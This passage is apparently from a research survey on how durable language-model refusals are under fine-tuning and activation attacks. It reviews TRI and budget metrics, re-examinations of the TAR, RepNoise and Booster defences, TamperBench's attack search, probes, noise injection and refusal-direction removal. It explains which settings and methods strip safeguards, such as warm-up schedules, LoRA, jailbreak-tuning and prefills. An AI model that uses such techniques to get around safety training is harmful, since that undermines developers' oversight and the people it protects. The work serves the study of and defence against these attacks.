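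If a model still refuses after fine-tuning, the test gives a lower bound on the training needed to remove refusals, but only for the attack that was tried. Another attack might succeed much sooner, and the next section covers how much seeds and training settings alone can change the result. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because it shows that the amount of training used was enough. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas independent testers find that the best defences resist several hundred.

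### The tamper resistance integral

A threshold uses one point on the curve. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead summarise the whole run. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. Their tamper resistance integral (TRI) is

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to T.

The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they must be averages over the run rather than totals over its 500 steps. Because the two quantities are multiplied before averaging, being safe at one time and capable at another adds little to a model's score.

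Dahlgren and Muhamed trained each of 11 models on four sets of attack data and tested it every 100 steps. They measured safety by the error rate on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, rather than by refusals. They measured capability by average accuracy on three general benchmarks. Each test used 100 questions per benchmark.

| Model | TRI |
| --- | --- |
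| Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

Representation rerouting disrupts the model's internal representations of hazardous knowledge, and TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Model size did not predict the score, since Qwen3 1.7B scored higher than both smaller and larger Qwen3 models. Safety and capability also fluctuated during training, sometimes recovering temporarily. A later recovery raises the TRI but offers little protection, because an attacker can stop training at whichever point suits them.

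The small differences in the middle of the table mean very little. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that latent adversarial training outperformed the undefended baseline, but the margin is 0.005, and the defended model is Llama 3 while the baseline is the later Llama 3.1. Halving the batch size lowered Llama 3.1's score from 0.314 to 0.292, which would put it below the model with representation rerouting. The clearer gaps at the top and bottom are more credible, especially because the leading models did well on all four sets of attack data.

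The paper reports two scores for the TAR model, 0.145 in the table and 0.161 in the text, and the model ranks last with either. On average, it got 91.7% of the biology questions wrong, whereas guessing among four options would get about 75% wrong. The model was probably failing to give valid answers, which would also explain its average capability of only 0.144.

That result shows how the TRI and the fine-tuning budget differ. If fine-tuning ruins a model's general ability, its TRI falls and it looks less resistant, but under the budget definition the attack has failed. Because the TRI is a single product, it can't separate ability that a defence destroys before the attack, which hurts ordinary users, from ability that the attack destroys, which hurts the attacker.

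Very different curves can also have the same TRI. Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6. One has a safety score of 0.9 for 250 steps and 0.1 for the next 250, while the other stays at 0.5 throughout. Both have a TRI of 0.30. The first has a budget of 250 steps whether the harmfulness threshold is 40% or 60%. The second has a budget of zero at 40% and never fails at 60%.

Llama-2's refusals collapsed within six fine-tuning steps, so testing every 100 steps would not show how quickly they fell. Its refusal rate (1 − ASR) averaged about 52% over those six steps. If its ASR had then stayed at 87.9%, the refusal rate would have averaged about 13% over 500 steps. Testing only every 100 steps and joining the points with straight lines would have given an average of 21%, because the first line would spread the six-step drop over 100 steps.

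### Removing a refusal and relearning knowledge

A model may fail to give a harmful answer because it refuses or because it lacks the necessary knowledge. To study the second case, O'Brien and colleagues removed documents from the training data if a keyword list or a classifier had flagged them as related to dangerous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had no instruction or safety training, so there were no refusals to remove.

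O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed from their training data, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance, which the researchers report was more than ten times that of existing post-training defences. Counting each time a training example was shown to the model, the attack was over 800 times as long as the one that raised Llama-2's attack success rate to 50%. This attack was meant to teach facts, while the Llama-2 attack was meant to switch off a behaviour, so the ratio does not compare the depth of two sets of refusals.

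Training on harmless text helps to tell hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. If a model can answer dangerous questions after training on text that contains none of the answers, it must have had much of the knowledge already. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. Harmless training can also weaken refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the same data hardly affected Gemma.

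Filtering seems to do much less for refusals. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters for 1,218 steps on harmful requests and answers. One of the models had been pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to the fine-tuning, and it was much easier to attack with a series of harmful examples in the prompt. They argue that a willingness to comply, unlike knowledge of a scientific fact, does not depend on a small set of documents that a developer can remove. The models were small, so this is tentative, but it fits the difference between the two budgets.

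The choice of test also matters. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-bio, and that three language models all answered the same 32% of questions correctly without seeing the questions. They removed those questions from one of their main tests. Fine-tuning could lower the safety score in a study that uses the original set, as TamperTest does, by teaching a model to exploit such patterns without teaching it any biology.

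### What a large budget can achieve

A tester can also set the amount of training in advance and measure how dangerous the model becomes. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for OpenAI before the company released GPT-OSS. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

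Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests reduced refusal rates to nearly 0%, while the model kept its ability on general benchmarks. This shows what a determined attacker could eventually achieve, but not how quickly the refusals disappeared. Testing with this much training is of little use for ranking models by how firmly they refuse, because almost any model will fail. In TamperBench, the most damaging attack on each of the 21 models raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

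Wallace and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-120B to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they combined specialist data with practice in using a web browser. The model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one test of long written answers, the released model had scored zero because it declined to answer. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the others. On a set of outside tests, the two models had similar average scores.

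In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 hacking challenges slightly improved results on professional-level problems, but the gain was within the margin of error. Every version scored zero on simulated network attacks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute many of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools.

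These results set a minimum for what an attacker could achieve, since better data or tools might have produced a more capable model. The comparison with other open-weight models is uneven because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models for harm. They probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become.

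## How far do fine-tuning results depend on the tester's choices?

The fine-tuning budget is the least training that removes a model's refusals, so its true value is a minimum over every attack that anyone could run. A tester can only try some of them. If A is the set of all possible attacks, S is the set the tester tries, and B(a) is the amount of training that attack a needs, then

min over S of B(a) ≥ min over A of B(a),

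because S is part of A. Adding an attack to S can lower the measured budget but never raise it. Measured durability is therefore an upper estimate of the true figure, and how far it overshoots depends on how well the tester searched.

A tester may need to run even a single attack several times, because fine-tuning involves chance. If an attack breaks a model in one run out of five, depending on the order of the training examples, a tester who runs it once will usually conclude that the model withstands it.

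A real attacker can repeat the fine-tuning run and keep the least safe model, so the tester should look for that model too. As with decoding settings, the tester should then score it again on fresh answers, in case luck inflated the first score.

### Two defences and their published results

Two defences for open-weight models show how large the overestimate can be. RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising*, trains Llama-2-7B-Chat further to keep its loss low on harmless text, raise its loss on harmful answers, and push the internal activations that harmful text produces towards random noise. The paper attributes the method's success to its "depth", meaning how thoroughly it removes harmful information from all the network's layers.

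To test RepNoise, its developers fine-tuned models with and without it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which control the size of each change to the weights. A classifier then scored the harmfulness of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model scored between 0.08 and 0.13. Ordinary safety training on 10,000 further refusals gave no protection, with scores of 0.74 to 0.76.

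Those experiments show how much the learning rate matters. With 1,000 examples, the undefended model scored 0.47 at the lowest rate and 0.73 at twice that rate. A model defended with Vaccine, an earlier method, scored 0.28 at the lowest rate and at least 0.70 at the next. Someone who had tested only the lowest rate would have credited Vaccine with protection that disappears when the attacker raises the learning rate.

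The second defence, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) and trains the model against simulated attacks. Each round of training runs a 64-step fine-tuning attack on the current model and measures how safe the result is. It then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the next attacked version will be safer. Another part of the training objective is meant to preserve the model's general ability.

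Most of the paper concerns dangerous knowledge rather than refusals. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The last column averages accuracy over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on a defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Subject | Undefended model (%) | TAR before attack (%) | TAR after attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
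| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model and 63.9% for the TAR version, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 61.7%. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3.

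### Repeating the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined both defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Xiangyu Qi was also first author of the 2024 work on shallow alignment. The team attacked the defended models that the developers had released, using only fine-tuning, which both defences were meant to withstand. They tested TAR's biosecurity version and left out its refusal version because the claimed benefit of the latter was marginal.

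The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in a fixed order and used greedy decoding, so repeating it gave the same result each time. Qi's team first kept the code, data and settings but shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The published scores fell within the range of their results. But at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Repeating the original test could not have shown how much the outcome depended on the order of the data.

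TAR was just as sensitive. Of three attacks its developers had reported, two left biosecurity accuracy near chance and one raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each passed 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

The training software also affected the results. Both defences had come with custom code for running the attacks. Qi's team replaced it with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, and kept the main settings the same. Against RepNoise, the attacks then succeeded more consistently and left the model as vulnerable as undefended Llama-2. Against TAR, they became more stable and generally more successful. In the RepNoise tests, the old and new trainers differed in several small ways, including which tokens counted towards the loss, so it isn't clear which detail changed the results.

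Qi and colleagues also traced some failed attacks on TAR to a jump in the training loss during the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model before it could learn anything. A learning rate that rose more slowly at the start and declined later largely removed the jump. With that schedule, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time, whereas with the original schedule it had sometimes failed.

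TAR's developers had specifically tried to avoid this weakness. They rejected an earlier training objective because it hindered the simulated attacker only in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Their replacement appeared to hinder the attacker throughout the run. If the re-examination is right, much of the protection still came from the opening steps, where an attacker can get around it by starting gently.

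### Prompt format and harmless training data

Some of the protection disappeared without any fine-tuning. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the standard WMDP test, which presents a bare question and compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's normal chat format, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-4o or human readers identify its choice. Accuracy rose above 45%, which showed that the model had kept a good deal of knowledge that the standard test could not detect.

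TAR's developers then released a second version, after removing biology material they had found in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. This version no longer improved when the prompt format changed, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

Training on harmless data also undid both defences. Just 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The TAR model regained much of its biosecurity accuracy after training on data its developers set aside as safe to keep. These recoveries suggest that the defences had hidden the information, as did the similar result for circuit breaking. This counts against the claim that RepNoise works by removing the information from every layer.

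The re-examination also turned up side effects that a narrower set of tests had missed. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Undefended | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful answers on HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
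| Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

The last two rows matter most for alignment depth. Both TAR models answered more harmful requests than the original even before any attack, so training meant to make one safeguard harder to remove had weakened another. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR may have undone some of the model's refusal training.

### What the defenders claimed, and how the claims changed

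According to the durability study by Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper originally claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests against 28 adversaries. The current version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and reports 26 adversaries. Its threat model now gives 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit. The paper cites the durability study and thanks five of that study's ten authors for discussions.

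Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledge that TAR's protection varies when the attacker uses unusual learning rates or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights instead of all of them. They think future work could easily fix this, because they patched particular weaknesses by adding similar attacks to the training. That may be true of any one weakness, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who chooses the method after the developer has released the weights.

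LoRA, the best-known parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, largely broke TAR in both groups' tests. It hardly affected the headline average because only two of the 28 attacks used it, while 20 were variants of the same attack on the same dataset. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 70%, the average is 28%, but an attacker who knows about those two will get 70%.

Based on these failures, Qi and colleagues recommend that testers repeat each attack with different seeds and report the worst result, use widely tested training software, and design attacks around the way a particular defence works. Testers should also check a broad range of abilities and other safety behaviours. Before saying that a model has unlearned something, they should try other prompt formats and fine-tune the model on unrelated data.

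The paper also asks developers to state which attacks they claim to resist, and compares this to the rating of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Developers could similarly claim that a model's refusals withstand a stated amount of training with a stated range of methods. RepNoise's developers came close to this by warning that high learning rates could break it, but the re-examination broke it at rates the developers had tested themselves.

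### TamperBench and its search

TamperBench follows several of these recommendations by searching for good attack settings for each model separately. Hossain and colleagues applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Two of the attacks fine-tune a model on harmless text, either in full or with LoRA, to represent a developer who weakens safety by accident. Two others use the same two methods with harmful examples, and a fifth uses harmful examples in French. Three more are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request is framed in a particular way. The ninth optimises artificial inputs to the network instead of changing its weights.

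For eight of the nine fine-tuning attacks, a search program tried 40 configurations on each of 21 models, using earlier results to choose later ones. It varied the learning rate, the schedule, the chat format and the number of steps, from 16 to 1,024. This took 6,720 training runs in total. The ninth attack used fixed settings because each run took seven to eight times as much compute. The lack of a search may be one reason this attack looked fairly mild on the larger models.

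The researchers measured safety with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Among the runs that met the utility constraint (a relative loss of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro), they reported the one with the highest harmfulness score.

The worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84 across all of them, but plain harmful fine-tuning averaged nearly as high, at 0.82 when all weights were trained and 0.81 with LoRA. Larger size did not protect against harmful LoRA training in a smaller trial, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83.

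These are still lower limits on harmfulness. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the harmful dataset from 64 examples to 3,000 raised the best LoRA scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. The main search kept the dataset at 1,350 examples, so more trials could not have shown the effect of a larger one.

### Why the attacked model has to stay useful

The utility constraint excludes attacks that leave a model compliant but useless, some of which the search would otherwise have selected. For example, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B that the search found under full harmful fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before the attack.

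A single test is a reasonable but imperfect check on general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and one of the coding tests also fell by at least that much in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on a test of biology research skills didn't rise or fall with MMLU-Pro scores, so meeting the MMLU-Pro constraint is weak evidence that an attacked model could still help with biology.

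The search may also have missed some successful attacks because of when runs were filtered. The search program looked for the highest harmfulness score, and Hossain and colleagues removed the runs that had lost too much ability only afterwards. Such a search will keep exploring a region of settings that produces high harmfulness scores, even if every run there loses too much ability. Building the ability limit into the search would probably uncover somewhat more harmful attacks on some models.

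The defended TAR model's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than that of undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the few visible improvements from any defence. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop was due to formatting, because 22% of the TAR model's responses did not give the answer as a letter. A more flexible grader raised its score only to 24%.

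The permitted accuracy loss is relative to each model's own starting score, so an attack on TAR had to preserve only about 16% accuracy, while an attack on the undefended model had to preserve about 40%. An absolute floor would require the same accuracy from both attacks. It would also show that the defence itself had caused some of the loss the constraint was meant to rule out.

Lost ability explains only part of TAR's lower harmfulness. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Its refusals may well be harder to remove, but a defence that reduces general ability this much is a poor way to show that.

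### Why Booster looked strong

TamperBench also tested seven defences, each on three starting models. Four of them, including Booster, left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the models still reached at least 0.70 on harmfulness. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used for CTRL caused a similar loss of ability. TamperBench used new implementations with mostly the published settings, so some failures could reflect the implementation.

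Several of the defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues added a weaker LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned Booster's settings against it, then searched again for the best weak and full-strength attacks on the resulting model. On Qwen3-8B, tuned Booster lowered the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The score after the full-strength attack was still at least 0.82 on every defended model in the experiment.

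If both attacks used batches of 16 examples, the weak one would train the model on about 20 harmful examples and the longest full attack on more than 16,000, counting repeats. Booster trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. This could plausibly protect the model while its weights are close to their starting values, but do little once a long attack has moved them further away.

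The researchers repeated the search against the defended model, so the 0.07 reflects more than Booster's resistance to one attack it had already seen. It is good evidence that Booster helps when a few harmful examples are mixed into a customer's training data, as might happen on a company's fine-tuning service. But someone who downloads the weights has no reason to limit harmful examples to 2% of the training data.

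### When every model fails

A worst-case score is useful for deciding whether to release a model's weights, but it is a poor way to compare how firmly models refuse. The scores of the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are all within 0.04 of each other. If each score is based on StrongREJECT's 313 requests and the attacked model refuses about one in ten, the standard error is nearly 0.02. A gap of 0.04 between the highest and lowest of several models could easily be due to chance.

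The remaining differences in score may have nothing to do with refusal. Under malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but they refused at similar rates, 12% and 10%. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were less specific and less convincing. A score that combines refusal with answer quality mostly measures quality when it is near its maximum.

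Averaging over attacks recovers some information lost in the worst-case score. Qwen3-4B and its base model differ by 0.04 in the worst case (0.85 and 0.89) but by 0.08 on average (0.76 and 0.84). But the averages for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters range only from 0.82 to 0.85. Each score in the average is already the best of 40 trials, so averaging does not remove the ceiling effect. The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes, as it did with TAR's 28 adversaries.

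Scoring accidental and malicious attacks separately is more informative than reporting only the worst-case score. CRL, a defence that trains the model to group its representations of harmful requests together, made no difference under malicious attacks, where the defended and undefended models both averaged 0.85. After fine-tuning on harmless text, the CRL model averaged 0.26 and the undefended model 0.35. This is modest evidence that CRL helps developers who customise a model in good faith, a benefit that the worst-case score doesn't show.

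Another option is to report the share of configurations that succeed. Suppose 60% of randomly chosen settings break one model and 5% break another. A random search of 40 trials will almost certainly find a successful attack on the first and has an 87% chance of finding one on the second, so a worst-case test would usually count both as broken. But an attacker choosing settings at random would need fewer than two tries on average for the first model and 20 for the second.

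The TAR experiments give this measure some support, because the defence made certain attacks less reliable without stopping them. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest a similar measure, based on the number and strength of the attacks a defence withstands. The share means little unless the tester first fixes the range of settings and samples from it at random. TamperBench's 40 trials would give a biased estimate, since the search program ran more of them in areas where earlier trials had done well. A skilled attacker also wouldn't choose settings at random, but would reuse a configuration that had worked on similar models.

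The evidence most directly supports measuring harmfulness at a small fixed budget. In the Booster experiment, the tuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 and the tuned Llama-3-8B scored 0.41 after the weak attack, but the full attack erased this gap. The tester still has to search for the best settings within the budget, or the result will again depend on one arbitrary learning rate. The evidence comes from two defences on three starting models, so it doesn't show that a small budget ranks ordinary models consistently. Repeating the search at several budgets, say 16, 64 and 256 steps, would show whether the ranking changes with the budget.

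## Can a model's internal activity show how firmly it refuses?

Anyone who has a model's weights can also record its internal activity as it refuses or complies. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, called its activations, and the next layer works from that list. The activations at a token also carry information about the text before it. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read one property from these numbers, such as whether the text is harmful. Most probes multiply each number by a learned weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold.

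Researchers have looked for internal indicators in three ways: reading a signal with a probe, disturbing the activations to see whether refusal survives, and removing the component that seems to produce refusal.

### How long a probe can detect harmful content

*Any-Depth Alignment* compares how models behave after a harmful opening to their answer (a prefill) and what a probe can detect in their internal activity. The researchers took the prefills from long harmful answers by a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply. On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill cut most aligned models' refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B-IT refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four benchmarks, while a version trained on recovery examples, the method of Qi and colleagues, refused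 47% to 61%.

To train the probe, the researchers collected about 20,000 harmless answers and 10,000 harmful ones and cut each to 500 tokens. Every 25 tokens, they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and recorded the activations at one of the marker's tokens. The probe was right more than 99.5% of the time on answers kept out of training. It worked best in the middle layers, such as layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. A probe that read the answer's last token instead of the marker did clearly worse.

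In the prefill test, *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that the probe flagged close to 100% of harmful answers at every length up to 2,500 tokens, five times as long as the longest text it was trained on. The probe raised few false alarms. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, it flagged 0.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in the XSTest benchmark, and no more than 1.8% of the questions in each of seven ordinary benchmarks.

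The probe may partly be detecting writing style. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful training answers came from a jailbroken GPT model and the harmless ones from two public collections, although the main text attributes both to the collections. If the appendix is right, the probe could do well by recognizing GPT's writing style, including in the test prefills, which came from a fine-tuned GPT model.

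Tests with jailbreak prompts largely avoid this problem, because the tested model writes the harmful answer itself. The table gives the average success rate (%) of four such attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. For the third column, the researchers inserted the marker every 25 tokens, let the model write up to 20 more tokens each time, and counted the attack as a failure if the model refused even once. For the last column, they applied the probe to the marker instead of letting the model continue.

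| Model | No defence | Marker inserted, model continues | Marker inserted, probe decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 76.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.0 | 31.5 | 5.0 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 98.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 |

The probe caught nearly everything, so style is unlikely to explain the whole result. Information about harm persists deep into an answer, and the third column shows that it can still lead to a refusal if someone inserts the marker. In ordinary generation, no marker appears mid-answer and the model continues answering. An example from Gemma 2 is consistent with this, though it covers only one prompt. Internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive while the model processed a harmful answer, then became active at the inserted marker.

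The table also shows why the probe is a poor measure of how firmly a model refuses. The probe missed 2.0% of attacks on both Llama-3.1 and Ministral, but inserting the marker stopped far more attacks on Llama-3.1. The third column ranks the five models in the same order as their undefended attack success rates, while the last column barely separates them. A model's response to the signal seems to be a better indicator of its safety than the signal's clarity.

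The paper also probed only aligned models. A base model is trained on a great deal of text about weapons and crime too, and its activations might separate harmful text from harmless text just as well. If they did, the separation would come from pretraining, and a high probe score would not be evidence of safety training.

### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the activations of three aligned models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the markers that follow it. At each position, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations of harmful requests that the model answered and of harmless requests that it refused.

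When the model accepted a harmful request, its internal activity at the end of the request resembled its activity for other harmful requests, but at the end of the markers it resembled its activity for harmless requests it had answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Activity at the end of the request therefore mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while activity at the end of the markers mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. This may be why *Any-Depth Alignment* found harmful and harmless cases mixed together at the marker before an answer had begun.

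A probe can find information that a model never uses. For instance, a classifier might read the length of a prompt from the activations even if length had no effect on the answer. To check that the harmfulness signal affects a model's answers, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. When they shifted the activations of harmless requests towards the harmful average, the models began to answer "Certainly". Shifting the activations towards refusal generally left the answer at "No". This is good evidence that the two signals do different things, and that the models use the harmfulness signal at least when someone asks them about harm.

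Models do not necessarily use their internal harmfulness signal when deciding whether to refuse. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples, after which the models accepted harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. The researchers report a similar result for the internal representation of refusal, so measuring either one would not necessarily have shown a tester that the models had stopped refusing.

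Internal readings may be more useful for explaining why a refusal failed. In some cases, persuasive rewording lowered the harmfulness signal, as if the request had become harmless. Attacks that added an optimised string of text or a jailbreak template mostly lowered the refusal signal, while often leaving the harmfulness signal high. A developer might respond differently to these two failures, though both count the same in an attack success rate.

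Fine-tuning can also change a probe's results. *Any-Depth Alignment* trained Gemma-2-9B-IT on harmless instructions for 1,000 steps, and the original probe still flagged over 99% of answers with 100-token prefills. But its miss rate on one kind of jailbreak prompt rose from 2% to 50% after 500 steps. Some of those misses may have been harmless answers, because the test counted every unflagged answer as a successful attack. After 500 steps of training on harmful examples instead, the miss rate was 20%. A tester who reuses a probe after fine-tuning therefore can't tell whether a change in its results comes from a change in the model's recognition of harm or in how the activations represent it.

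### Disturbing the activations

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's activations, which a probe only observes, would make it stop refusing. For each of 100 AdvBench requests, they added random noise to one layer's activations before the model generated each new token. Another model judged whether the answer was safe. They repeated this for every layer in 12 open models, producing 43,200 answers.

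The study reports two success rates. Let A(i, l) be 1 if noise at layer l leads to a harmful answer to request i, and 0 otherwise. The max-layer attack success rate (MASR) and the peak-layer attack success rate (PASR) are

MASR = mean over requests of (max over layers of A(i, l))

PASR = max over layers of (mean over requests of A(i, l)).

MASR counts a request as a success if noise at any layer works, while PASR uses only the single most vulnerable layer. MASR corresponds to the any-strategy rate in the FAR.AI prefill study, and PASR to the best-strategy rate. Gu and colleagues repeated the test on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with three random seeds.

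| Seed | MASR, base | MASR, aligned | PASR, base | PASR, aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 48 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

For the aligned model, MASR averaged 0.95 (standard deviation 0.03) and PASR averaged 0.54 (standard deviation 0.12). The variation in PASR, which Gu and colleagues consider modest, is large enough to reverse the comparison with the base model. The aligned model looks much safer than the base model with the first seed and less safe with the third. The paper's main results also use seed 42 but give the aligned model an MASR of 0.96 instead of 0.92, so the seed can't be the only thing that varied between runs.

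MASR is more stable mainly because it is close to its maximum. With 32 layers, each request gets 32 attempts, so harmful answers and judging errors both accumulate, as they do in repeated sampling. The judge was right on 79 of 100 human-labelled answers, but the study does not report how many of its errors were false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, independently at each layer, a model that never gave a harmful answer would have an MASR of about 81%.

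The noise Gu and colleagues added was as large as the activations themselves, although they describe the disturbances as small. They rescaled it to match the mean and standard deviation of the activations at that layer. Because the noise has as many values as the activations, matching both also gives it the same overall magnitude. Random noise usually points at nearly a right angle to the original activations, so adding it turns them by about 45 degrees, which could disrupt far more than refusal. As a control, testers could ask harmless questions under the same noise and count how many the model still answers correctly. They could also increase the noise gradually and record the smallest amount that breaks refusal, much as a fine-tuning budget is the least training that breaks it.

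The rescaling was necessary because activations have different scales in different models, so the same amount of noise can disrupt one model far more than another. Gu and colleagues measured the effect of rescaling with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. Without rescaling, noise raised the perplexity of answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 886 to more than 620,000, but the same noise raised it only from 4.0 to 6.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. With rescaling, the perplexity under noise was 702 for Llama and 7.8 for Qwen. Llama's starting value of 886 is implausibly high for text that the model wrote itself, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute numbers.

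The direction of the disturbance also matters. Gu and colleagues tried a direction calculated to change the probability of a harmful opening. This raised the PASR of the aligned Llama-3.1 model from 0.41 to 0.82 but lowered that of its base model from 0.69 to 0.64. The aligned model therefore looked more vulnerable than its base model, although it had looked safer under random noise. As with fine-tuning attacks, a score applies only to the disturbances tested, not to every disturbance of the same size.

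### Removing the refusal direction

Instead of adding noise, a tester can remove the part of the activations most closely tied to refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a candidate refusal direction:

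r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

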